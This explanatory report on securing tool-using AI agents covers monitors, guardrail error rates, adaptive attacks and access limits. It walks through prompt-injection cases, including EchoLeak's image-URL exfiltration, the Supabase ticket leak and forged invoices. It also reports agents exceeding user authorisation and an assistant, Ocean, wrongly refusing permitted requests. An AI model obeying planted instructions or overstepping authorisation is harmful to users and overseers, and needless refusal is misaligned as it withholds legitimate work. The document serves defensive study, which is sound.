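**Every payment is later confirmed.** No check of this kind can enforce this rule, because no confirmation exists yet when the assistant proposes a payment. If the check refuses the payment, it may block one that would have been confirmed a minute later. If it allows the payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes. The actions so far never prove a violation, because the confirmation could still arrive. Adding a deadline would make the violation visible, but only after the payment.

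A system avoids this problem if it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. Theorists have long known that holding actions back lets a monitor enforce more rules. The company can instead require a confirmation before each payment. The check can enforce that rule exactly, because a payment without an earlier confirmation breaks it as soon as the assistant proposes the payment.

### Permitted calls that are still wrong

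Exact enforcement only helps if the rule captures what the user wanted. *ToolFence* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, compares two attacks. In the first, a user asks for a summary of a Slack conversation, and a malicious message tells the agent to find a private document and send it to an outside address. A check can stop this fairly easily because summarising doesn't require the document tool. In the second, a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, but someone has tampered with the bill. A check on tool names won't catch this because the job requires both reading the bill and calling the payment tool. The check also can't refuse every value from a file, because the user told the agent to take the recipient from one.

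The check therefore has to examine the arguments and confirm that each one comes from the right source. In *Agenra*, the developer can require that a recipient's address come from a designated directory and that the message body come from a step that removes confidential fields. A similar rule for the invoice assistant would allow payments only to the account in the company's supplier records, so it would block a payment to a new account number given in a forged invoice.

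Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge errors that the monitor can't catch. If the directory holds the wrong address, the monitor follows its rule and sends the report to the wrong person. If the developer forgets to restrict the source of the body, any public text can go out, including text the task never called for. Where a person must approve a call, the monitor confirms that the approval exists and covers that exact call, but it can't check whether the approver made a good decision.

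*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Completing the task was no evidence that an agent had stayed within its authorisation. GLM 5.3 completed almost every task, but in one setup 24.8% of its runs both completed the task and exceeded the authorisation. A monitor that checks only whether the task succeeded would pass all of those runs.

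### Harmless calls that add up to harm

Two tool calls that are harmless on their own can do harm together, as with reading mail and sending it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tests a policy system on an agent that can query a database and update a project on GitHub. The policy permits each tool on its own but blocks the agent from using one after the other, because the update could carry database records outside the company. STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks that combine harmless calls, reports success rates above 90%.

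Checking each call against the agent's earlier actions helped in Muruaga's tests. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this approach in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval or similar step before a risky type of action, such as a deletion, a payment or sending data out, and replayed recorded runs through a standard monitoring program. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads a record, asks for confirmation and deletes the record. The monitor raises no alarm because the confirmation comes before the deletion. In another, the agent exports data with no approval in the recorded run, and the monitor raises an alarm.

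The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, too many for automatic blocking. In the banking tasks they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, so a flag there is very weak evidence of an attack.

The recordings are mostly at fault. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so a rule against payment without approval flags every payment, and a list of risky words would work equally well. Kekatos and colleagues found that rules discriminated better when they used relationships in the record, such as where a payee's details came from. A developer who wants history-based checks should therefore record approvals, times and the source of each value from the start.

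Those records need protection too. An attacker who could plant a single line in the record defeated a simple check on sources in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by tying each value to the lookup that produced it, without reducing detection or adding false alarms. For the invoice assistant, an account number would have to come from an actual query to the supplier records, and an email mentioning the number wouldn't count.

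## Measuring how often a guardrail fails

A guardrail can receive every relevant fact in time to act and still decide wrongly. Its miss rate, β, is the share of harmful actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. Developers estimate both by running the guardrail on examples with known correct labels. Neither rate means much alone, since a guardrail that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but a false-block rate of 100%.

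### The trade-off between the two errors

Many guardrails give each proposed action a risk score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more acceptable ones. Some harmful actions get lower risk scores than some acceptable ones, so no threshold separates the two groups.

The more a guardrail's scores for harmful and acceptable actions overlap, the more acceptable actions it must block to keep its miss rate low. Ray had 23 models score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them harmful. With its threshold set to miss at most 10% of the harmful instructions, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of them but blocked 78% of the acceptable ones. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, the scores overlapped much less. With the same 10% target, a model with 7 billion parameters missed 6% of the harmful calls and blocked 3% of the acceptable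 ones. A model with half a billion parameters met the target only by blocking every call.

A judge has to trade misses against false blocks wherever its threshold is set. At each miss rate, the information it has about an action determines the lowest false-block rate it can achieve. Ray uses a classical theorem in statistics to show that no ensemble or wrapper working from the same information can go below that minimum.

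Giving a guardrail the context behind a tool call can help it tell authorised calls from unauthorised ones, but only if its model can use that context. Ray took 123 tool calls and presented each one twice, changing only whether the instruction behind it came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that received only the call could do no better than chance. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model given the same context scored both versions equally in 108 pairs.

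When harmful actions are rare, most actions a guardrail blocks will be acceptable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and the guardrail misses 5% of harmful actions and blocks 10% of acceptable ones. On average it blocks 9.5 harmful actions and 99 acceptable ones, so more than 90% of the blocked actions are acceptable.

### How small miss rates add up

Let *q* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful. An action does damage if it is harmful and the guardrail misses it, which has probability *q*β. The probability that one action does no damage is therefore 1 − *q*β. If the actions are independent, the probability that *H* of them in a row do no damage is (1 − *q*β)^*H*, so the chance of at least one miss is

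1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*

With *q* = 1% and β = 5%, one action in 2,000 gets through and does harm. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9995^1,000, or about 39%. Halving β to 2.5% lowers it to about 22%. Over 10,000 actions, the same improvement only lowers the chance from 99% to 92%, so a busy agent will eventually have a miss unless β is tiny.

To compare this with narrowing access, suppose the invoice assistant proposes 1,000 payments, 1% of them harmful, and each harmful payment takes as much as the credentials allow. The credentials currently allow a payment of the full $400,000 balance, which an attacker can take only once. Narrower access would limit each payment to the $8,000 the job requires.

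| Arrangement | Miss rate | Largest payment | Chance of at least one miss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $400,000 | 39% | $157,000 |
| Better guardrail | 2.5% | $400,000 | 22% | $88,000 |
| Smaller payments | 5% | $8,000 | 39% | $4,000 |

To reduce the average loss to $4,000 by improving the guardrail alone, the developer would have to cut its miss rate from 5% to about 0.1%. The limit on each payment doesn't make a miss less likely, and an attacker could split a theft into several payments, so the company would also need to limit the total.

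It is also hard to show that a miss rate is as low as 0.1%. If a guardrail misses none of *n* independent harmful examples, a developer can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 examples with no misses.

Ray describes a way to set the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share δ of runs include a violation. The procedure limits the miss rate for each action to δ/*H*, where *H* is the number of actions in a run, so the guarantee holds even if every action is harmful. It needs at least *H*/δ − 1 known violations, and with fewer it blocks everything. A 5% limit over 1,000 actions would require 19,999 violations. AgentDojo has only 35, and Ray used half of them at a time to set the threshold. With a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything, even for runs of a single action.

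### When misses are not independent

The formula assumes that each action is equally likely to be harmful and that misses are independent. In practice, misses cluster. A guardrail that passes one forged invoice will probably pass the next one from the same forger. At the same overall miss rate, clustering makes a run with no misses more likely, but a run with one miss is likely to have several.

Results from repeated attacks show the clustering. Every attempt by an attacker is harmful, so *q* is 1, and if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − β)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injection attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and more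 than 99% for a hundred. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when independent attempts would have made success almost certain.

This is probably because nearly every attempt fails in some situations, while a few attempts are enough in others, and the single-attempt figure averages over both. A developer who knows only the average can't tell which kind of situation their own agent will be in.

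The formula also gives too low a figure if the developer measured β on first attempts and attackers then learn what works.

Clustering matters even more when a developer stacks guardrails and blocks an action if any of them flags it. Two guardrails that each miss 5% of harmful actions would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they missed the same cases. Adding the second guardrail can also block more acceptable actions. If each guardrail blocks 10% of them, the pair blocks between 10% and 20%, depending on how much their false blocks overlap.

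Some evidence suggests that judges miss the same cases. Ray tested 11 judges from several developers by adding one fixed 16-token phrase to the text they judged, without changing the harmful instruction. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 23% to 80%. Two Claude models missed slightly less, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The phrase would not have affected a spending limit in a policy layer, because the limit checks only the amount.

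Other evidence suggests that some models have different weaknesses. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) compared three models on 21 attack scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario the attacker succeeded against Opus 60% of the time and against GPT-5.4 and Gemini only 7% of the time. A second guardrail from another developer may therefore catch attacks that the first misses. A team can test this by running both guardrails on the same harmful cases and counting those that both miss.

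### Testing with the agent running

A test on a fixed list of actions leaves out what the agent does after a block. The agent may stop, lose track of the task or find another route to the same result. Ray proves that two systems can have identical judges, and behave identically when nothing is blocked, yet need different amounts of blocking to be safe. In Ray's example, one system stops after a block, while the other proposes a new violation. A developer therefore has to test the agent with the guardrail switched on.

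Ray did this with Qwen2.5, a small open-weights agent with 7 billion parameters, on AgentDojo's simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Planted instructions were meant to redirect the agent, and a judge scored each tool call before it ran. Ray ran each arrangement 949 times.

| Judge | Attacks that succeeded | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
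| 7 billion parameters, lenient threshold | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, strict threshold | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The strict judge stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, this judge was the 3-billion-parameter model that rarely distinguished a user's instruction from a planted one in the paired test, and Ray acknowledges that it stopped attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a judge, but the strict judge still blocked 85% of calls, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

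The lenient judge had little downside, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. Ray tried Gemma-2-9B at three thresholds on the banking and Slack tasks, and none reduced successful attacks significantly. On the banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls and reduced successful attacks from 12 to 9 out of 144.

Blocking also caused some attacks to succeed. Ray reran 389 matched pairs of runs, with and without the strict judge. In 34 pairs, the attack succeeded only without the judge. In five, it succeeded only with the judge, because the block had led the agent to take different actions. For the lenient judge, the counts were 29 and 22, so it caused about three-quarters as many successful attacks as it prevented.

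These results come from a weak agent and two particular settings, and Ray doesn't treat them as the best possible. A stronger judge with fuller context could offer a much better trade-off between stopping attacks and finishing tasks. The results are still a good reason to ask any vendor who advertises a low attack rate how many tool calls the product blocked and how many tasks the agent finished.

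### The wrong kind of harm

Llama Guard 3 is Meta's classifier for harmful content in conversations. Ray ran it on the same two sets of examples as the other judges. On the 60 tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and blocked 9% of the acceptable actions. On AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of the injections and blocked 10% of the acceptable instructions.

The miss rate rose from 15% to 46%, while the false-block rate barely changed. A developer who judged the classifier by complaints about blocked work would not notice the increase. With *q* = 1% and 1,000 actions, the formula gives a 78% chance of at least one miss at the 15% miss rate and a 99% chance at 46%.

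A content classifier looks for categories such as violence or hate. A planted instruction to forward a file fits none of these categories, since forwarding files is ordinary office work. More context might have helped Llama Guard, because the AgentDojo examples were bare instructions with no record of who gave them. But a classifier trained on harmful content would still need to learn what counts as an unauthorised action. Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar gap in models that refused a request in words while carrying it out through a tool.

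### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set contains the attacks known when it was compiled, and developers tune their defences until they pass. An attacker who knows about a defence can keep changing the attack until it works, so the miss rate on the test set may be a poor estimate of the miss rate in use.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences separately, letting attackers adapt to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content. The attacks came from automated methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attackers succeeded more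 than 90% of the time against most of them.

Two of the defences rely on wording or marking in the prompt to keep the model on its task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but when attackers adapted, they beat both defences more than 95% of the time. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported attack success rates above 50% against each of eight defences built for agents.

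These figures do not mean that 90% of real attacks get through, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all, not how hard it is to break. Someone who sends the same text to thousands of mailboxes may do no better than the fixed tests suggest. The adaptive figures apply to an agent worth attacking individually, such as one that can empty a company's bank account.

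Newer models do better, but fixed tests still make them look safer than they are. In Jain and colleagues' test, attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first attempt counted. The success rate rose to 8.3–19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds and could revise its approach after each reply. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so even an adaptive test can miss weaknesses if it uses a single attacker.

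In the commissioned test described earlier, all 720 injection attempts against the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then made a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Rehberger's result supports Willison's doubts about the mode more strongly than the commissioned test did.

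Both results can be accurate. The 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If only the 72 scenarios count as separate evidence, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4%, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would give. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's attack was of a different kind.

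### Injection resistance in 2026

Developers now report injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI gave figures for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). It therefore failed on 2.87% of indirect attacks, nearly 300 times the rate for direct ones. An agent that reads email faces mainly indirect attacks, so a developer should look for the indirect figure first. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 had the same weakness, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

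Anthropic's figures are lower still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 33.6% after only ten attempts. That figure may come from a different version of the test, but the improvement is large either way.

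A low attack success rate for one scenario can still mean a substantial risk over many. If a company faced 50 unrelated campaigns of 15 attempts each, and each campaign had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. As with the 72 scenarios, zero successes in 129 is consistent with a true rate of about 2%, even for attacks of the same kind.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so this resistance comes from the model itself. But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested and was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A model that resists injection well may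 therefore still comply with a harmful request from its own user.

As models improve, the tests become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models scored too well on commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal remaining weaknesses, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new ones. The security vendor PromptArmor says that the attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, succeed against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in finding them, but long tasks are closer to how companies use agents than tests that use a single web page.

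### The case for guardrails

Guardrails are still worth the money. Many attackers reuse known text and move on if it fails. A defence that stops 99% of fixed attacks blocks most of these attempts, and it may need only a few lines in a prompt or a call to a small classifier. Even halving the miss rate is well worth doing when each loss is small.

Guardrails also slow down a determined attacker. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safeguards reduced the chance of a successful attack on Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is still a high failure rate, but an attacker who needs dozens of attempts leaves dozens of blocked actions in the logs. A company that watches those logs has a chance to suspend the agent before an attempt succeeds, unless the first one works.

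Classifiers have done far better against narrow classes of harmful text. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025. Their developers list allowed and forbidden content, use a model to generate examples of each, and train classifiers on those examples to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a single method that made the chatbot answer most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

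Anthropic now uses classifiers to limit help with cyberattacks too. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, and says it chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it works on reducing false positives. With the wider margin, Anthropic accepted more harmless requests being blocked in return for fewer harmful ones being missed.

That choice is practical because most users never ask for anything close to the forbidden material. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions, although the filters seemed quite sensitive. But an average over all users can hide a very high rate for some of them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent organisations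 tried to test the model, the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. A developer should therefore measure false blocks on the agent's own tasks.

### Whether that success carries over to tool use

Classifiers are likely to do worse on tool calls than on forbidden text. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can often recognise them from the text alone. A $5,000 payment can be harmless or disastrous depending on who asked for it and whose account receives it. In Ray's paired test, the harmful and acceptable calls were identical, so no classifier could have told them apart without the context.

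A wide safety margin is also less practical for the invoice assistant. A developer can lower the threshold and inconvenience few people if legitimate requests are very different from forbidden ones, but here a threshold low enough to catch most forged invoices would stop much of the company's ordinary business. Passing a flagged payment to a weaker model wouldn't help, because that model would be given the same forged invoice.

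Attackers also need fewer successes against an agent than against a chatbot. Someone who wants a chatbot's help making a weapon needs many detailed and correct answers, so a classifier that catches some of them can still spoil the attempt, whereas a thief exploiting an agent needs only one payment to go through. A miss rate that is good enough for a chatbot may therefore be much too high for an agent.

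The measurements mostly support this. Llama Guard's miss rate was three times as high on the AgentDojo injections as on the curated violations, and GPT-6 Sol resists injections from outside content less well than direct ones. The strongest evidence on the other side is that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which suggests that training can carry much of the resistance over to tools. But that resistance comes from the model rather than a separate guardrail, and Rehberger's result on Claude Code is a reminder that attacks outside the test may still succeed.

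Classifiers should do better on tool calls whose harm is visible in the call itself. For example, a classifier can scan outgoing email for secret keys, which look much the same whoever asked for them and which an agent rarely has a good reason to send. The developer can set it to flag even loose matches, because few ordinary messages contain anything like a key. Most of the invoice assistant's worst actions, including a payment to the wrong account, can't be recognized from the call alone.

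## Restricting the data the agent can read

Most confidential information is harder for an output filter to recognise than a secret key. Once a contract or a medical note is in the model's context, the filter has to recognise it however the model words it and through whichever channel it leaves. Data the model never received can't leak from its context, so it is safer to first restrict what the agent can read.

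### Why an output filter is a weak lock

Suppose the invoice assistant's mailbox contains a list of salaries, and a filter searches outgoing messages for the figures on it. The filter would miss the sentence "she earns a little over twice what Tom does", which contains none of those figures but may disclose nearly as much. A filter built on a language model might catch that sentence, but unless it compared messages, it would probably miss a disclosure split between two of them, with a figure in one and the name in the other.

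Averages can also reveal one person's data. Suppose 12 employees earn $70,000 on average, and the 11 other than Priya earn $68,000 on average. The totals are $840,000 and $748,000, so Priya earns $92,000. Each average is an ordinary statistic, so a filter that examines one answer at a time has no basis for blocking either. Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

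An agent can also leak data without including it in its answer. Microsoft (2025) describes leaks through links, tool calls and images whose web address contains the data. It also notes that if an outsider can tell whether the agent called a certain tool, each call or omission can reveal one bit. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one number from a million, and a filter on the agent's replies would have nothing to inspect.

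Where it can, Microsoft prefers defences that guarantee a particular attack will fail. Permissions that limit what the agent can read do this, whereas injection detectors only make an attack less likely to succeed.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Office applications such as Outlook, Word and Teams. When a user asks a question, it retrieves relevant material and adds it to the model's context. According to United Nations University, it can draw on emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations. It works with the user's permissions, so it can't open a document the user couldn't.

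In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the user a single email. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it from published accounts. The email contained planted instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about something internal, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents. Its answer then included an image address that pointed to the outsider's server and contained some of the confidential data. The user's application automatically requested the image to display it, which sent the data to the outsider's server without the user clicking on anything.

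The attack got past three protections. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it let through the email, which read like normal business correspondence. An output filter removed links to outside sites, but it missed some link formats. The application could load images only from approved domains. This rule blocked the outsider's server, but one of the approved Microsoft services could fetch content from other addresses and relayed the request.

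Copilot couldn't send email by itself. A developer who listed only its tools might have concluded that it couldn't communicate externally, even though the program that displayed its answers could.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish before publishing in June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence of anyone targeting a customer. EchoLeak therefore shows what the design allowed, although nobody is known to have lost data through it.

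Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began stripping some links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that its patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. Stripping links removes one route for data to leave. Excluding external messages comes closer to addressing the cause, which Gruss described to Goldman as the use of trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

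Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed by design if Copilot never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. But in their table of defences, they mark an internal-only default as unable to stop the final leak. They ran no experiments, so both are judgments. The first seems right if the exclusion is strict, because an email can't redirect a model that never reads it. A default that lets outside email back in for some questions would give less protection.

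A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to reach the same data by combining three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search, The Next Web reports. One click on a link to a genuine Microsoft domain could have exposed the user's emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Microsoft has fully mitigated that vulnerability too. Both fixes were worth making, but neither changed how much Copilot could read on a user's behalf.

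Microsoft points out that an attacker who gets past the defenses can reach only what the user can reach. How much this limit helps depends on the user. A new employee may have access to very little, but a finance director can probably open most of the documents an attacker would want.

### Whose permissions apply

The user's permissions don't limit an agent that queries a database through a more powerful account. Supabase, which provides databases to app developers, supports row-level security, a set of rules that decide which rows each user may read. These rules can let a customer see only their own support tickets.

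In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a leak that these rules did nothing to prevent (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). In the demonstration, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's connector, using a role that bypasses all row-level security. One ticket contains instructions planted by the customer who wrote it. Cursor follows them, reading private data and writing it to a field the customer can see.

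Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that row-level security remained fully enforced and that no customer has reported such a leak, but it concedes that the connector had higher privileges in this case. These statements are compatible because the rules were in force but didn't restrict the role the agent was using.

Supabase had already added guardrails. It wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the results, and it tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to trick. It also experimented with classifiers. Supabase said these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". It now tells developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use a development copy or anonymised records instead.

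Supabase also recommends a read-only mode, in which the agent's queries run as a database user that can't write. This would have blocked the demonstrated leak, because the agent couldn't have written anything into the customer's ticket. But the agent could still have read the private data, and another tool might have sent it out.

A read-only agent can disclose data even without an attacker. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes Ocean, an assistant in the internal operations app of the software consultancy Evil Martians. Ocean wrote its own database queries, and the code around it accepted any single query that only read data. This seemed sufficient while most of the data was open to the whole company. Then the company moved its peer reviews into the app, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them.

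Nobody was sure, so the team tried it on demonstration data. They asked Ocean for the active review assignments, including feedback and scores, and it returned everything, plus a column of reviewers' names they hadn't requested. The app's rules about who could see which reviews still worked on its pages. But Ocean queried the database with the app's access rather than the employee's, so those rules didn't apply to it. Platonov and Turner recognise this as a confused deputy, with an ordinary employee in place of the attacker.

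They fixed it by declaring, for each table, which rows the current user may reach through Ocean and which columns Ocean may return. For peer reviews, Ocean can return only the user's own active assignments as a reviewer, without the feedback or scores. Ocean can still write free-form queries for tables open to everyone, but for restricted tables it has to use a simpler tool that applies the limits.

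Ocean cannot read a table that has no declaration, so forgetting to write one exposes no data. The default for columns is riskier, because a declaration with no column list lets Ocean read all of them. If someone later adds a sensitive column to such a table, Ocean can read it without anyone having approved that access.

### Six steps for narrowing access

The order below starts with the identity behind each query, because the later limits depend on it.

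An agent that acts for one employee should sign in as that employee, with the narrowest scope the service offers. The employee's own rights are an upper limit, since most people can open far more than any single task requires. OWASP counts it as excessive permissions when a tool reads one user's files through an account that can open everyone's. An agent that runs unattended has no user to sign in as, so it needs its own account, with access only to what its job requires.

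**2. Enforcing row and column limits in the database.** A limit in the database applies to every query the agent's account makes, including ones the developer didn't anticipate. Rows and columns need separate rules, because an employee may be allowed to know that a review exists but not to read its score. Some databases, such as SQLite, have no user roles or row-level security. Evil Martians uses SQLite, so it enforces the limits in the application's code, and they work only if all of Ocean's queries pass through that code.

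These limits can also have bugs, so developers need to test them. Microsoft lets a company stop Copilot from summarising emails with certain confidentiality labels, although Copilot can still give the user a link to those emails. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails anyway. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that a coding error let Copilot Chat pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February.

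Graham Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Microsoft maintained no unauthorised access had occurred. That fairly answers the charge that people read each other's mail, but the companies had set the rule to keep this text away from Copilot, and an attack like EchoLeak could extract any text Copilot reads. A simple test, such as putting a labelled message in each folder and asking Copilot about it, would have found the bug.

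**3. Fetching only what the task needs.** An agent may be entitled to read thousands of records over a year but need only one today. A tool that takes an invoice number and returns that invoice exposes much less than a tool that accepts any search phrase. If the agent must search, the developer can limit the date range and the number of results. Evil Martians caps each free-form query at 500 rows. The developer should also cap the total for a session, because an agent can repeat a query with different terms.

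**4. Remove sensitive fields before they reach the model.** Software can replace a sensitive value with a reference that another tool uses to look up the real value when needed. For example, the invoice assistant can request a payment to a named supplier, and the payment tool can look up the account number, so the model does not need to receive it. This catches every value when the sensitive data has its own field. In free text, a classifier has to find the data and will sometimes miss it. Detection is still easier here than at the output, because the classifier checks the original text before an attacker can get the model to reword it.

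**5. Separating sessions that read untrusted content.** Reddy and Gujral recommend sorting retrieved material by how much the company trusts its source, and answering each question from material at one level of trust. Copilot would then use outside emails only when the user explicitly asked for them. Supabase suggests CaMeL, a design in which a quarantined model processes untrusted data and a privileged model controls the system's actions.

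In any of these designs, developers have to decide what may pass from one side to the other. A free-text summary of a malicious email could repeat the email's instructions, while fixed fields for an amount and a date leave very little room for an instruction, although either value may still be false.

**6. Limit outward destinations.** The developer lists the addresses the agent may contact and blocks all others. The list has to cover both the agent's tools and the program that displays its answers. Reddy and Gujral advise against wildcards, which approve every address under a domain. After EchoLeak, developers should also check whether an approved service forwards requests elsewhere. Microsoft removes routes out of Copilot that the product doesn't need, which is safer than filtering them. Even careful designs can leak data. Willison's posts tagged *exfiltration-attacks* include a 2026 case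 in which a researcher got data out through a web-fetching tool that Anthropic had designed to prevent such leaks.

### Applying the steps to the mailbox

The invoice assistant needs only new invoices and suppliers' replies, so the company can begin by giving it a separate account and mailbox. An ordinary mail rule copies messages from the 80 suppliers' addresses into this mailbox, and the assistant's credential works only there. The contracts, staff records and password resets stay in the old mailbox.

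The company deletes the copies after three months. If the suppliers together send about 300 messages a month, the new mailbox holds about 900. Before the assistant reads a message, software replaces any bank account number with a reference to the supplier's record.

Criminals can forge a sender's address or take over a supplier's account, so the copied messages are still untrusted. The company therefore runs a separate session for each supplier, and each session can open only that supplier's messages. This follows David C's advice to lower the model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing. The assistant can reply only to the address in that supplier's record and only in plain text, which can't load an image.

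The table shows how the first five steps reduce the damage from one bad session. The figures are illustrative and assume that invoices are less sensitive than the rest of the mailbox.

| What one session can read | Messages | Largest loss from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mailbox | 60,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Three months of mail from all suppliers | 900 | $20,000 |
| Three months of mail from one supplier | About 11 | $250 |

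Using the smaller mailbox cuts the largest loss by a factor of 100. If the agent could still read the whole mailbox, an output filter would have to stop 99% of leaks to reduce the average loss as much, including leaks by attackers who could keep rewording the data. With a separate session for each supplier, an attacker would have to succeed in all 80 sessions to cause even the $20,000 loss. Limiting destinations reduces the risk further, because any leaked message would go to the supplier on record, who already wrote or received most of those messages.

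The worst-case loss for the assistant falls from $2,450,000 to $450,250. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from payments and deleted mail, which limits on what the assistant can read don't affect.

### What narrower access costs

The smaller mailbox will sometimes lack something the assistant needs. It won't contain an invoice from a new supplier, or the older messages in a dispute about a delivery from six months ago. Someone at the company has to deal with these cases and keep the list of suppliers up to date.

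Restricted data also takes longer to query. In one test, Platonov and Turner asked Ocean about a pending review and the projects the user had shared with the person under review. Ocean needed six tool calls to answer, whereas before the change it could have combined the tables in a single query.

The limits also made Ocean too cautious. When a user asked to see all the reviews happening in the company, Ocean replied that it had no tool for that, although it could have listed the ones the user was allowed to see. The team changed the prompt to explain that "all" means all the rows the user may see, and Ocean then listed the permitted reviews. A prompt rule was enough here because the database limits still applied, so if the model ignored the rule, the user would only get an unhelpful answer.

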